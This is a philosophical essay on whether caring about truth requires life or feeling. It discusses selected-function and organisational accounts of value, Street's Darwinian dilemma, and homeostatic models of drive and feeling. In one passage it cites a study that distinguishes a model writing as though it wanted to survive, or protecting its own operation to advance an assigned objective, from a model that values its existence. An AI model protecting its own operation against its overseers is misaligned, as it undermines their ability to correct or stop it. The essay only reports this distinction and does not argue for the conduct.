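# Survival, Feeling and the Concern for Truth: Whether Caring About Truth Needs a Biological Basis

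## What it means to say that caring about truth depends on life

Some biologists and philosophers hold that good and bad came into the world with living things. On this view, called the *biological account of value*, water is good for a plant because it helps the plant survive and reproduce, and frost is bad for it because it hinders both. Nothing is good or bad for a stone. The account seems to imply that only living things can care about truth, because caring about truth is a way of valuing something. Some defenders require feeling as well as life. The implication matters more now that many people take advice from artificial systems that have no metabolism, no offspring and, as far as anyone can show, no feelings.

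### Four relations to the truth

Three cases help clarify what caring about truth would be. A thermometer hangs on a wall and shows 68 degrees. A thirsty antelope crosses dry country towards a place where it drank last week. A scientist who has defended a theory for ten years sets up the experiment most likely to refute it, because she wants to know whether the theory is true even if the answer hurts her.

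*Accuracy* is a match between a system's representations and the world, whether or not the system cares about the match. A thermometer can have it. The philosopher Robert Brandom compares a thermometer whose needle moves when the temperature drops below 70 degrees with an equally reliable person who calls out under the same conditions. Only the person applies the concept of 70 degrees; the thermometer doesn't understand what its dial shows. Reliability alone is therefore not enough for understanding, let alone for caring about truth.

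A thermometer that shows 50 degrees in a warm room is faulty only relative to what people want from it. If its owner keeps it as an ornament, the wrong reading doesn't matter. Belief seems to have a standard of its own, which doesn't depend on what people want from it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* points out that a person who imagines that snow is black has made no mistake, but there is something wrong with the belief that snow is black. A *standard of correctness*, in this sense, is one by which a false belief counts as defective and not merely as different from a true one.

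The standard applies even to people who do not care about it. A gambler who believes that his luck is about to turn because he enjoys believing it has a defective belief, though he has no wish to find out whether it is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* recounts Ernest Sosa's comparison with coffee, in which somebody who detests coffee can still recognise a good cup. A person can therefore judge by a standard, or be subject to one, without wanting anything to meet it.

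The antelope wants water, and it will get water only if it is right about where the water is. An *instrumental concern for truth* is seeking truth because it serves some other goal. It is doubtful that an antelope has such a concern in the full sense, since it may have no idea of truth at all. But its search is similar, because getting the location right matters only as far as drinking matters. A clearer case is a traveller who looks up the platform for her train and stops caring about the platform if the train is cancelled.

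The scientist, whose interest continues after the payoff, has a *final concern for truth*, which means she values truth for its own sake. The encyclopedia's entry on epistemic value illustrates the general distinction between instrumental and final value with cash in a mattress, which is good only for what it buys, and health, which people want both for what it lets them do and for its own sake. A final concern for truth need not extend to every truth. The scientist can be indifferent to the number of grains of sand on a beach, and she may well not want to hear how a film ends before she has seen it.

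Her conduct fits what Brandom asks of conscientious believers, who do not let their wishes bias their assessment of the evidence and who actively look for opposing reasons. But her conduct does not prove her motive, because a scientist who wanted a reputation for honesty, or who feared that a rival would refute her first, would also have reason to run the same experiment. Whether her concern for truth is final depends on why she runs the test, which an observer may have trouble finding out.

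Whether a person values truth is a separate question from whether truth deserves to be valued. She can value it for its own sake even if, from some impartial standpoint, it has no special worth. She also need not think that its worth lies in truth alone. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, discuss the contrast between final value, which a thing has when it is valuable for its own sake, and intrinsic value in G. E. Moore's sense, which depends only on the thing's internal properties. Philosophers who study knowledge have a parallel dispute. Veritists, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* describes them, count only accuracy as having final epistemic value, so a mind could meet their standard perfectly without loving anything. Linda Zagzebski counts a love of truth as well.

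### The biological terms

The antelope's *fitness* is its expected success in surviving and reproducing. Biologists usually compare the fitness of rival individuals or types within a population, for instance by how fast each type multiplies. In *self-maintenance*, which the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called autopoiesis, a living system continually produces the parts and processes that keep it in existence. The antelope's body turns grass and water into the muscles and gut it uses to find and digest more. This makes its existence *precarious*, meaning that the antelope, unlike a stone, will cease to exist unless it keeps acting to sustain itself.

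*Homeostasis* is the keeping of internal variables, such as temperature or energy, within the range that allows survival. A thermostat also uses feedback to hold a temperature steady. In 1943, Norbert Wiener and his colleagues argued that talk of purpose, in animals and machines alike, meant nothing more than control by feedback, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026). The biological account of value needs a sharper contrast than feedback can supply, and precariousness is one candidate. The people in the room need the temperature that the thermostat maintains, but the thermostat itself would survive a cold night undamaged.

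If thirst feels unpleasant to the antelope and drinking feels pleasant, these feelings have *valence*, a negative or positive character. A trait's *selected function* is the effect that led natural selection to favour its ancestors. Hearts are for pumping blood because ancestral hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners survive. Noses hold up glasses, but that is not their function because they were not selected for it. The idea also allows for malfunction, since a damaged heart that cannot pump is still for pumping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes organisational theories, which define a trait's function by how it helps maintain a self-maintaining system, and thereby itself. On these theories, a heart has its function because the blood it pumps feeds the whole animal, including the heart muscle.

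A living thing can have some of these features with little or none of the others. A mule can rarely have offspring, so its fitness is close to zero, yet it maintains itself and gets thirsty. A plant grows deeper roots in a drought, but few people think the drought feels bad to it. Most animals have all of these features, so it is easy to treat "alive" as a single condition.

### The argument

The case for tying truth to life runs as follows.

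1. To care about truth is to value it.
2. Only a being for which things can go well or badly values anything.
3. Things go well or badly only for beings that are alive. (Some add: and that can feel.)
4. So only such beings can care about truth.

A further step applies the conclusion to machines.

5. Present AI systems are not such beings.
6. So present AI systems cannot care about truth.

The reasoning is valid, so the dispute is over the premises, and it depends largely on what "value" means. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen (2026) defines values broadly, as systematic preferences, and allows that AI systems have some, which he calls acquired preferences to contrast them with the inherent values of organisms. If valuing requires only systematic preferences, premise 2 fails by his account, because a system can have steady preferences with nothing at stake for it.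 If valuing requires something richer, premise 2 becomes more plausible but premise 1 becomes less obvious, since someone could ask why caring about truth requires the richer kind of valuing. The argument would prove nothing if it used the broad sense of "value" in premise 1 and the richer sense in premise 2.

Premise 2 is also a weaker claim than it may look. It requires only that things can go badly for the person who wants the truth, not that the truth be good for her, so the scientist's painful result is not a counterexample. Nor does the premise imply that anything for which things can go badly cares about truth. Things go badly for a plant in a drought, but it does not follow that the plant values water, let alone truth. Being alive is at most a necessary condition, so a defender must still explain how some living things got from needing water to wanting to know whether a theory is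 true.

Most of the argument's biological content is in premise 3, and what that premise excludes depends on which feature "alive" refers to. A version based on self-maintenance includes the plant, while a version based on valence probably excludes it. A machine that had to keep itself going, but had no ancestors and no feelings, would meet a condition based on precariousness but not one based on ancestry or feeling.

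The step about present AI needs its own support, and authors who reach similar verdicts give different reasons. Heylighen argues that such systems do not produce or sustain themselves. According to *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a language model's text does not come from a system that forms beliefs or has stakes. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) instead describes behaviour, observing that AI agents do not at present question their representations, look for evidence against them or revise core beliefs on their own initiative, and that they generally cannot correct their errors without outside feedback. The paper supports the point about self-correction with a 2023 study, which is old evidence for a claim about current systems. Better training could make the whole observation obsolete without making any machine alive.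 The biological argument would be unaffected, because on its premises a non-living system that constantly looked for its own mistakes would still not care about them.

This also means that conduct alone is unlikely to settle the matter. *Justice After Identity* (2026) distinguishes between a model writing as though it wanted to survive, protecting its own operation because that advances an assigned objective, and experiencing its existence as valuable. Behavioural research can investigate the first two but cannot establish the third. The same caution applies to truth. A model can write what someone who loves truth would write, and it can pursue accuracy because its objective rewards accuracy. An observer could grant both and still ask whether truth matters to the model for its own sake.

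### Three senses of "necessary"

The claim that caring about truth depends on life means that life is in some sense necessary for it. Life is *historically* necessary if caring about truth in fact arose from it. It is *constitutively* necessary if nothing without life would count as caring, and *practically* necessary if there is no workable way to produce caring about truth without it.

Chess shows how much the historical, constitutive and practical senses of "depends on life" can differ. Chess-playing depended on life historically, because living people invented the game and for centuries were the only ones who played it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses chess to explain the constitutive sense, on which an act does not count as a chess move unless the rules of the game apply to it. Those rules don't require a player to have a metabolism, so a program that moves a bishop along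 a diagonal makes a chess move, and being alive is not part of what chess-playing is. Whether life was necessary in practice was a separate question. Before anyone had written a strong program, a sceptic could reasonably have doubted that a machine would ever play well, and the way to answer him was to build one that did.

A defender of the biological account can fairly reply that a chess program makes its moves without minding whether it wins, and that minding is what is in dispute. The chess example shows that a historical claim does not entail a constitutive one. It leaves open whether caring about truth is more like making a chess move or more like minding whether one wins.

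Constitutive claims come in two strengths. Some follow from the meaning of a word, as "bachelors are unmarried" does, while others describe the nature of a thing and have to be discovered, as "water is H2O" was. A defender who holds that life is part of the nature of caring, as hydrogen is part of the nature of water, can accept that people easily imagine a caring robot, since people once easily imagined that water was an element. But this defender needs the sort of evidence that chemists had, and cannot rest the case on the meaning of "caring".

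History is part of what makes something a selected function. If a heart's function consists in what ancestral hearts did, a perfect copy assembled from scratch would pump blood but have no selected function. If valuing needs functions of this kind, then a past of natural selection, or of something sufficiently like it, is part of what valuing is. Philosophers disagree about whether selected functions create any value.

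The numbered argument requires constitutive necessity, since line 4 concerns what can care about truth. The observation that every known truth-lover has been an organism supports only the historical claim. Much of what people write about machines concerns the practical claim. Johannes Jaeger (2023) holds that living and algorithmic systems differ fundamentally, but his conclusion about engineering is only that true general intelligence is extremely unlikely to come out of the current algorithmic framework. Heylighen takes feeling to require a self-maintaining process, which is a constitutive claim, but he does not restrict feeling to biological organisms. He adds only the practical claim that nobody is yet ready to build an artificial system of the required sort. A new kind of machine could disprove the practical claim without affecting the constitutive one.

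### Defenders and opponents

Heylighen and Jaeger are among those who now defend a deep divide between organisms and machines. Jaeger restated his view in July 2026 on the Brain Inspired podcast, in the episode *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*. Heylighen builds on work by Tom Froese and by Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio. Ayn Rand made life the basis of value in her ethics, while the neuroscientists Antonio Damasio and Mark Solms emphasise feeling. On the other side, Robert Nozick criticised Rand's argument, and Nick Bostrom holds that intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, questions the focus on subjective experience, though he is discussing which beings deserve moral consideration. Most of these writers discuss value, agency or moral standing in general, and few take the further step of applying their views to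 truth.

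## How selection and self-maintenance are said to create value

Anyone who claims that things go well or badly only for living beings has to explain how being alive makes anything good or bad. Biologists and philosophers have offered two explanations. The first is that natural selection favoured certain traits because of what they did, so traits of the same kind can now succeed or fail at doing it. The second is that an organism falls apart unless it keeps working to sustain itself, so some conditions are good for it and others bad, whatever its ancestors did. The two explanations agree about most organisms but differ on a few unusual cases.

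### Functions from natural selection

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Both are effects of the heart, but only pumping is its function, and it is hard to say why. In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that pumping is the heart's function because it both explains why the heart is there and results from the heart being there. Read literally, this makes an effect of the heart explain the heart's own existence. As Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) explain in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided this circularity by explaining a heart's presence through the pumping of earlier hearts rather than its own.

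This history provides a standard that a damaged heart fails to meet. Unlike the standard for the thermometer on the wall, it doesn't depend on what anybody wants, which is the main reason selected functions appeal to people who hope to explain value scientifically. Millikan extends the idea from organs to beliefs.

Natural selection often works by killing, so an animal that could learn which berries were poisonous only by eating them would learn too late. Donald Campbell, who founded the study of knowledge as a product of evolution, held that animals carry internal substitutes for natural selection, which he called *vicarious selectors*. Heylighen gives taste as an example. When an animal bites a berry and spits it out because it tastes bitter, the taste has selected against swallowing, and the animal survives. Taste can play this role because ancestors that rejected bitter things tended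 to outlive those that swallowed them.

A stand-in such as sweetness can be wrong, since some sweet fruits are poisonous. Heylighen answers that selection eliminates animals that systematically make such mistakes, and that evolution has added later selectors on top of earlier ones. For example, pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, and the later ability to anticipate pain lets it avoid the bush. But selection eliminates a mistake only if it reduces the number of offspring. An animal that spits out a bitter but harmless berry loses only a mouthful of food, so its descendants could keep making the same mistake for a very long time.

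Bacteria have selectors too. In *chemotaxis*, a swimming bacterium steers by changes in the chemicals around it. It changes direction when the concentration of food falls or the concentration of poison rises. It turns again if conditions keep getting worse, and carries on once the food gets denser. The bacterium can reach the food this way without any map of where the food is, because it only has to register whether conditions are improving.

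"Improving" is a value word, and it isn't obvious that the bacterium's machinery justifies it. Suppose a chemist releases a substance that triggers the food sensors but contains no nourishment, and the bacterium swims towards it. According to the theory of selected functions, the sensors have failed, because they are for finding food and have led the bacterium to something else. To claim that the outcome is also bad *for the bacterium*, one has to say what the bacterium stands to lose. The natural answer is that it will starve, and starvation depends on what the bacterium needs now, not on what its ancestors did.

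### Value from self-maintenance

The philosopher Hans Jonas, writing in the 1960s, started from metabolism. A stone lasts by keeping the matter it has, but an organism has to keep finding new matter to replace its own, and it can fail. Jonas concluded that an organism, unlike a stone, has a concern for its own existence. Maturana and Varela similarly described living things as self-producing, but at first they denied that living things have purposes. Varela later changed his mind, and in 2002 he and Andreas Weber argued that a self-producing system that can perish has a point of view from which things matter. A sugar molecule, for example, is food only in relation to something that can live on it, such as a bacterium.

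Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist, found a gap in this argument. A cell either is producing itself or has stopped. That gives it something to lose, but doesn't explain why too little food is worse for it than plenty if it survives both. In 2005 Di Paolo added a requirement he called *adaptivity*. An adaptive system registers that it is drifting towards the limits of what it can survive, and acts to turn back before it reaches them. Conditions can then be better or worse for it by degrees. The bacterium that turns when its food thins out seems to be a simple example.

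Matteo Mossio and Alvaro Moreno, working with Cristian Saborido, developed a more formal version, which starts from a nonliving example, a candle flame. The flame sustains the burning that produces it by keeping the temperature high enough, turning wax into vapour and drawing in fresh air. Mossio and colleagues call this kind of loop *organisational closure*. They hold that closure is enough to create norms, because the system must behave in certain ways to keep existing, and so the conditions of its existence are the standard for its activity.

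They do not think that the parts of a flame have functions, because those parts all contribute to a single pattern and one cannot tell their contributions apart. In a living cell, the membrane keeps the right concentration of chemicals inside while DNA acts as a template for proteins, and the cell itself makes both. On this account a trait has a function if it meets three conditions:

- It helps to maintain the organisation of the system.
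- That organisation produces and maintains the trait.
- The system makes distinct structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

The heart meets all three conditions. Oxygen fails the second, because the body needs it but doesn't make it, so Mossio and colleagues call it useful but not functional. A heart is defective when the body still produces and maintains it but it no longer helps to maintain the body. On the selection account, holding up glasses is not a function of the nose. For Mossio and colleagues, it can be a secondary function, because it contributes to a more complicated way of living that also keeps the nose in existence.

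One kind of organism can have several such ways of living. No human survives without blood circulation, but a person who goes blind can find new ways to get food and move about. What an organism must do to stay alive therefore depends partly on how it has stayed alive so far.

Mossio and colleagues object that knowing what a trait was selected for does not show what it does for an organism now. If ancestry alone determines what a trait is for, the trait could have a function while doing nothing for the animal. Millikan and Neander reply that an account based on present effects cannot distinguish what a trait is for from what it happens to be useful for. The example of a nose that holds up glasses gives this reply some support. Mossio and colleagues can rank warming the air above holding up glasses as a function of the nose, but they accept that the ranking depends on which way of living one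 treats as basic.

### Cases that separate the two accounts

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp, destroys him, and by chance turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. Suppose this copy, Swampman, walks home and drinks a glass of water. Because its heart was assembled from scratch, it has no selected function, so if it stops beating, it has not failed at anything it was for. On the organisational account, however, the heart has the function of pumping from its first beat, and water is good for Swampman as soon as its body needs some.

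Millikan accepts that Swampman's organs have no functions in her sense, which depends on selection. She compares her theory of what functions are to the chemical theory of what water is. Chemists do not give up the claim that water is H2O because someone can imagine another liquid that looks the same. The comparison is a fair defence of using selected functions in biology, but it gives less support to basing value on them, because it is hard to believe that Swampman could die of thirst without anything going badly for it. A machine that had to keep itself running, but that nothing like selection had shaped, would raise the same question without requiring a freak accident.

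Some traits spread because of an effect they no longer have, which is the reverse of the Swampman case. On the selection account, such a trait still has its function but fails to perform it, whereas on the organisational account it no longer has that function.

The sterile mule shows that selected functions and fitness are different foundations for value, though writers often mention them together. A mule's heart has a selected function because the mule descends from horses and donkeys whose hearts pumped blood. Even its ovaries have a selected function, which they fail to perform. But if "good for the mule" means "raises the mule's own chances of leaving descendants", then almost nothing is good for it, because those chances stay close to zero whether or not it gets a drink. That definition wrongly implies that water does a thirsty mule almost no good. On a self-maintenance account, water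 is good for the mule because it will die without it.

Reproduction is a further problem for the self-maintenance account. In many species of octopus, the mother guards her eggs without eating and dies at about the time they hatch. Selection favoured this behaviour because it leaves more young octopuses, and it serves that function in each mother, but it works against her own self-maintenance. Mossio and colleagues accept that reproductive traits have no function for the individual that has them. They suggest instead that successive generations form a larger self-maintaining system in which reproduction does have a function, though they acknowledged in 2009 that nobody had yet worked out a theory of such systems.

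Craig Delancey had proposed a simpler account, in which functions within one life and functions across generations are different kinds of function. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological organization and cross-generation functions*, reject this split. They argue that semen helps sustain a self-maintaining organisation by fertilising an egg, in the same sense as a heart does by pumping blood.

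This may save a single definition of function, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants to explain value. If the mother's fast has a function because it maintains something that outlasts her, then any good the fast does belongs to that larger system. But a succession of octopuses doesn't get hungry or want its eggs to hatch, so if it has a good, a thing can have a good without being able to value anything. Peter McLaughlin, who also defends an organisational account, goes further. Saborido and colleagues report that he thinks a self-reproducing system could have a good even if it were not organic. He would therefore deny that only living things can have a good, although his account began as an account of organisms.

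A candle flame has no selected functions. Fires start other fires, but the new fires don't inherit small differences that make them better at spreading, so selection can't act on them. Appealing to self-maintenance makes the flame harder to exclude, because a flame sustains itself and can go out. Heylighen excludes it on the grounds that an external force drives the flame, whereas evolution has turned that force into an internal drive in organisms. If having evolved is part of what makes the drive count, the account depends on history after all, and nothing is good or bad for Swampman. If evolution is only how organisms acquired the drive, Heylighen needs to say what the drive consists in now.

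Di Paolo's adaptivity requirement excludes the flame, since a flame in a draught does not detect that it is close to going out and act to prevent it. The flame is harder for Mossio and colleagues to deal with, because they deny that its parts have functions but grant that closure creates norms, which implies that there is something a flame ought to be doing. Even their denial of functions may depend on how finely one describes a candle, since the flame produces a pool of melted wax, a separate structure that helps to feed it. In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2017) describe closure more strictly, as a network of mutually dependent constraints, and think it highly unlikely that anything outside biology achieves it. They regard it as controversial whether systems like the flame determine themselves in some simpler way.

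### Objections to both accounts

Heylighen calls fitness the fundamental value of living things, but animals do not aim at fitness. A bird feeds its chicks because an open beak prompts it to. A reed warbler will also feed a young cuckoo that has pushed the warbler's own eggs out of the nest. This disposition evolved because it usually helps warblers raise their own young, but in this case it lowers the warbler's fitness.

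A defender can reply that vicarious selectors were always meant to work like this. Fitness explains why the warbler has the disposition, and the bird needn't know anything about it. This explains the disposition well, but it means abandoning the idea that the bird values fitness. If the warbler values anything, it values feeding whatever is in the nest. The same goes for people who put sweetener in their coffee. Their taste for sweetness evolved because sweet foods supplied energy, but they want the sweetness and are often glad to avoid the energy. Similarly, if curiosity evolved because it helped people survive, it would not follow that a curious person wants the truth *in order to* survive.

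People also knowingly reject survival or reproduction for other ends, as when they take vows of celibacy or starve themselves in protest against a government. Heylighen can answer that reasoning and social norms are further layers in the same hierarchy of selectors, and that they direct an inherited drive towards more distant opportunities. That might explain why someone skips a meal to finish a piece of work. It is a strained explanation of a hunger strike that ends in death, because the striker has no later opportunities. A defender could retreat to the claim that evolution produced the capacity to choose such ends, which is plausible but supports only historical necessity.

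The organisational account allows the better reply that food remains good for the hunger striker, and she knows it, which is why refusing it is a sacrifice. But this reply separates what is good for her body from what she values. She can recognise what her survival requires and still care more about something else. So valuing involves more than recognising what helps the body survive, and a defender of the biological account still has to explain what else it involves.

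It is also unclear whether something's being good for an organism gives anyone a reason to act. Sunlight is good for the weeds in a garden, but the gardener has no reason to provide it. Defenders can reply that they never claimed otherwise. In a modest version of the account, "good for the weed" means roughly "helps the weed to live" and implies nothing about what anybody should do. This version is hard to refute, but it claims very little. A concern for truth involves treating some things as reasons, as a scientist does when she takes a failed prediction as a reason to doubt her theory. The modest version does not explain how anyone comes to have reasons.

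A stronger version has to get from what a system needs to what it *ought* to do. Mossio and colleagues take this step by treating the conditions of a system's existence as its norms. But "the flame must stay hot or it will go out" only describes what will happen if the flame cools. It implies that the flame ought to stay hot only if going out would be bad, which is what the account was meant to establish. Defenders might reply that an organism's whole activity, unlike a flame's, consists in staying alive. Even so, it follows only that the organism would no longer exist if the activity stopped. Jonas would add that the organism is concerned about its own existence. If that means it feels some concern, then the account also requires feeling.

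### Street's Darwinian dilemma

The philosopher Sharon Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that if evolution explains why people value what they value, this is a problem for *realism*, one common view of value. She defines realism as the view that some things are good, or some acts right, independently of all our evaluative attitudes. Those attitudes include desires, feelings of approval and considered judgements, even the ones people would have after careful reflection.

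Street starts from the claim that selection has greatly influenced what people value. Almost everywhere, people think that they have reason to do what helps them survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay kindness. They could have held the opposite views, but ancestors who did would have left few descendants. She thinks selection acted on simpler tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's pull towards helping another that has groomed it, and not directly on these judgements. The tendencies later influenced what reflective creatures came to believe. If humans had evolved to be more like the social insects, they might care about their own survival only so far as it was useful to the community. She admits that the evolutionary story is partly speculation and presents her argument as conditional on its broad outline being correct.

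A realist has to say how selection's influence on our values is related to the independent truths about value. If there is no relation, Street argues, letting selection form one's values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides decide the course. The boat would reach Bermuda only by luck, and in the same way most of our values would probably be mistaken. A realist may reply that people can correct their values by reflecting on them. Street agrees that reflection has changed our values a great deal, but people can assess one value only by relying on others, and if selection distorted all of them, the values they rely on are distorted too.

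The other option is to say that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise the truth about value, as it favoured cheetahs that could run fast. Street calls this the *tracking account* and treats it as a scientific hypothesis that competes with the *adaptive link account*. On the adaptive link account, evaluative judgements helped people to reproduce by getting them to act in certain ways. Ancestors who thought they should look after their children did so, and had more surviving children as a result. This explanation works whether or not the judgement was true, so it is simpler than the tracking account. It also covers tendencies that many people now reject, such as treating outsiders worse than members of one's own group. To explain that tendency as recognition of a truth, a defender of the tracking account would have to argue that outsiders really do deserve worse treatment.

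The biological account of value may seem to escape the dilemma. If being good for someone just consists in helping her to live, then goodness is an ordinary natural fact, and it is easy to see why selection would make animals sensitive to threats to their lives. Street discusses a similar case, in which the good in question is a long life for a woman called Ann. On one view, which Street draws from Peter Railton, a long life is part of Ann's good because she would want herself to want it if she were fully informed. If her attitudes changed enough, her good would change too. Street does not count this view as realism and does not object to it here. On another view, a long life is part of Ann's good even if she has no interest in it and would have none however much she learned.

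Street's dilemma applies to the second view. Selection could have made Ann's ancestors good at noticing predators and cliffs. It is much harder to see how it could have made them good at noticing that a person's good consists in longevity rather than something else. Knowing that would not have helped them leave more children, since they only needed to avoid the dangers themselves.

A defender might answer that survival really is good, so selection led people to value something good without their ancestors having to track truths about value. But this answer assumes that the defender knows survival is good, and selection would have made that belief seem obvious even if it were false. Explaining why people value something therefore does not show that it is valuable.

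An evolutionary explanation of why we value something also does not show that the thing is worthless. Street concludes that value depends in some way on the attitudes of those who do the valuing. This partly suits the biological account, because it implies that nothing was good or bad before there were valuers, and as far as anyone knows the earliest valuers were alive. But it gives no reason to think that a valuer has to be alive. If value depends on attitudes, we still need to know what can have the relevant attitudes, and the appeals to selection and self-maintenance have not established that.

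Realists have not accepted Street's argument. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to a tracking relation between moral attitudes and moral facts all fail, so a realist can accept the relation. According to *Reason monolithism* (2023), the form of realism defended by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon does not need a tracking relation and so avoids Street's version of the dilemma, but it faces another version. Anyone who thinks that survival is good regardless of people's attitudes needs some reply of this sort to succeed, but the more modest claim that water helps a plant to live does not depend on one.

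The dispute extends to truth, since selection presumably influenced how people form beliefs as much as how they act. A common response to Street, set out in a course handout called *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), is that her argument proves too much because, if it refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief. People who can accept that what they have reason to *do* depends on their attitudes may still find it absurd to say the same about what they have reason to *believe*. For example, a gambler's losses seem to give him a reason to doubt that his luck is about to turn, whatever he cares about. Someone who applies Street's argument to belief would have to say that the losses give him this reason only because of some attitude he has.

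## Whether valuing requires feeling

The hunger striker knows what her body needs, but valuing involves more than such knowledge, and feeling is an obvious candidate for the missing part. Damasio and Solms both think feelings do something for an animal that its reflexes cannot. If they are right, and nothing else could do the same thing, then the argument tying concern for truth to life should require feeling as well as self-maintenance.

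### What feeling might do for an animal

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, start from homeostasis. They describe feelings as a mental expression of the state of life in the body, with a critical role in regulating behaviour. Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, explain how this might work. A person's core temperature has to stay at about 36.5 to 37.5 °C. When a mammal gets too hot, it cools down by sweating or panting, without having to decide anything. Natural selection supplied these reflexes, which work well in the conditions in which they evolved.

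Solms and colleagues then imagine animals in a burning building. Breathing normally keeps oxygen and carbon dioxide in balance, but here it fails because the air contains too much carbon dioxide. If the animals cannot tell how they are doing, they will move more or less at random, and only those that happen to do the right thing will survive. Selection may eventually turn that move into an instinct, but only after other animals have died.

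An animal that feels itself suffocating is more likely to survive because it can use the feeling to judge each move and change course before it dies. If the feeling gets worse as it runs down one passage, it can turn back and try another. Solms and colleagues regard this ability as the basis of choice and of learning from experience. They add that an animal can attend to only a few needs at once, so it feels the ones that matter most in its present situation. For example, a lecturer may not notice a full bladder until the lecture is over, unless the need becomes too urgent to ignore.

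This is a plausible account of why feelings would be useful, but the bacterium also registers that things are getting worse and changes course when its food thins out. Solms and colleagues can answer that the bacterium follows a fixed routine, whereas the animal in the fire has to rank several needs in a situation that no routine covers. That difference is real, but it is harder to establish whether it is the difference between feeling and not feeling.

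### Reward as a fall in drive

*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) describes the link between bodily needs and behaviour mathematically. In reinforcement learning, an animal or a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Keramati and Gutkin derive the reward from the state of the body, whereas the theory usually takes it as given.

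Each quantity that the body regulates, such as glucose or temperature, has a current level *h* and a set point *h\**. The animal's *drive*, D, is the distance between its current state and its set points:

D = (|h₁\* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂\* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The numbers *n* and *m* control how steeply the drive rises as the body moves away from its set points. When both are 2, D is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance. (Keramati and Gutkin give 1 as the value for this case, but their formula would then just add up the deficits.) The reward from eating or drinking is the amount by which it reduces D.

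Suppose an antelope is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. Its drive is √(9 + 16) = 5.

| | Food deficit | Water deficit | Drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 4 | 5 | – |
| If it drinks to the set point | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| If it eats to the set point | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Drinking brings the larger reward. The size of the reward also depends on the other need. If the antelope were not hungry, the same drink would reduce its drive from 4 to 0, for a reward of 4. Keramati and Gutkin count this dependence as a strength of the theory, because real needs interfere with one another. For example, hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

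If the antelope does both, its total reward is 5 in either order: 2 + 3 if it drinks first, 1 + 4 if it eats first. It has a reason to drink first only if it gives less weight to later rewards. If the second reward counts for nine-tenths as much as the first, drinking first is worth 4.7 and eating first 4.6. Keramati and Gutkin prove this more generally. For an animal that discounts the future, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps its body closest to the set points, with later deviations discounted in the same way.

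They also simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units from a set point and had no information about which states were dangerous. Over 1,500 steps, the agents' average state converged on the set point, and no agent strayed more than 61 units from it. The agents learned to turn back from danger without first reaching the extremes. This ability is much of what Solms wants feeling to explain, yet the simulation consisted of a few numbers and a rule for updating them, and few people would think it felt anything.

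### Why needs cannot simply be added up

Solms and colleagues object to combining needs in a single sum, because an animal has to meet each need separately. If overheating and suffocation each scored 8 out of 10, the total need would be 16 out of 20. An animal could lower that total by escaping the heat but still suffocate because it did nothing about its lack of air.

Measuring distance instead of adding the deficits leaves the same problem. Suppose that a deficit of 10 in either need is fatal. An animal with two deficits of 8 is alive and has a drive of about 11.3. If it cools down completely while its shortage of air rises to 10, its drive falls to 10, so the formula assigns a reward of 1.3 to a change that kills it. Keramati and Gutkin's formula allows larger values of *n*, which make large deficits count for more. With *n* at 4, this change becomes a punishment, but the same fatal outcome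 is still rewarded if the animal starts with two deficits of 9. Any fixed value of *n* rewards some fatal changes of this kind.

The remedy is to track each limit separately. Solms and colleagues acknowledge that an animal must ultimately use one criterion to choose between actions, but they want that criterion to come from a model that keeps the needs distinct. This is a sensible correction that a programmer could implement.

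More boldly, they suggest that the felt qualities of experience, such as the difference between feeling hot and feeling breathless, might have their evolutionary origin in the fact that needs differ in kind, as height differs from weight. But a doctor's chart also keeps height and weight in separate columns, and it feels nothing. An animal may have to keep its needs separate in order to survive, but it doesn't follow that each of them must feel like something.

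### Regulation and felt experience

A system can detect that it is drifting from a safe state, prioritize that information and change what it does. Whether it feels anything while doing so is a separate question. The word "feeling" can refer to either the regulation or the experience, so it is easy to give evidence of regulation and draw a conclusion about experience.

Solms and colleagues think that if a state is good or bad from a creature's own point of view, differs in kind from its other states and takes priority over them, then that state just is a feeling. They also argue that how a feeling feels affects behaviour in a way that how a colour looks does not. Swapping one person's experience of red with another's experience of green would change nobody's behaviour, but a person whose pleasure and pain were swapped would soon make fatal choices. Solms and colleagues concede in a footnote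 that this argument shows only that such a state, if conscious, cannot feel just any way at all, not that it has to be conscious.

Behaviour doesn't settle the matter either. Zebrafish return to places where experimenters have given them cocaine, which has no nutritional value, and a natural explanation is that they like how it feels. In a straw poll at a 2024 conference in Kathmandu, specialists in animal and machine consciousness chose this kind of behaviour as the most compelling test for consciousness. But Keramati and Gutkin explain the similar appeal of saccharine without mentioning experience. In their account, an animal uses taste to estimate how much a food will reduce its drive, and a sweet taste without calories makes the estimate too high. They give the same explanation for why thirsty animals worked to get water by mouth but did not learn to work for water delivered straight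 to the stomach, where they couldn't taste it.

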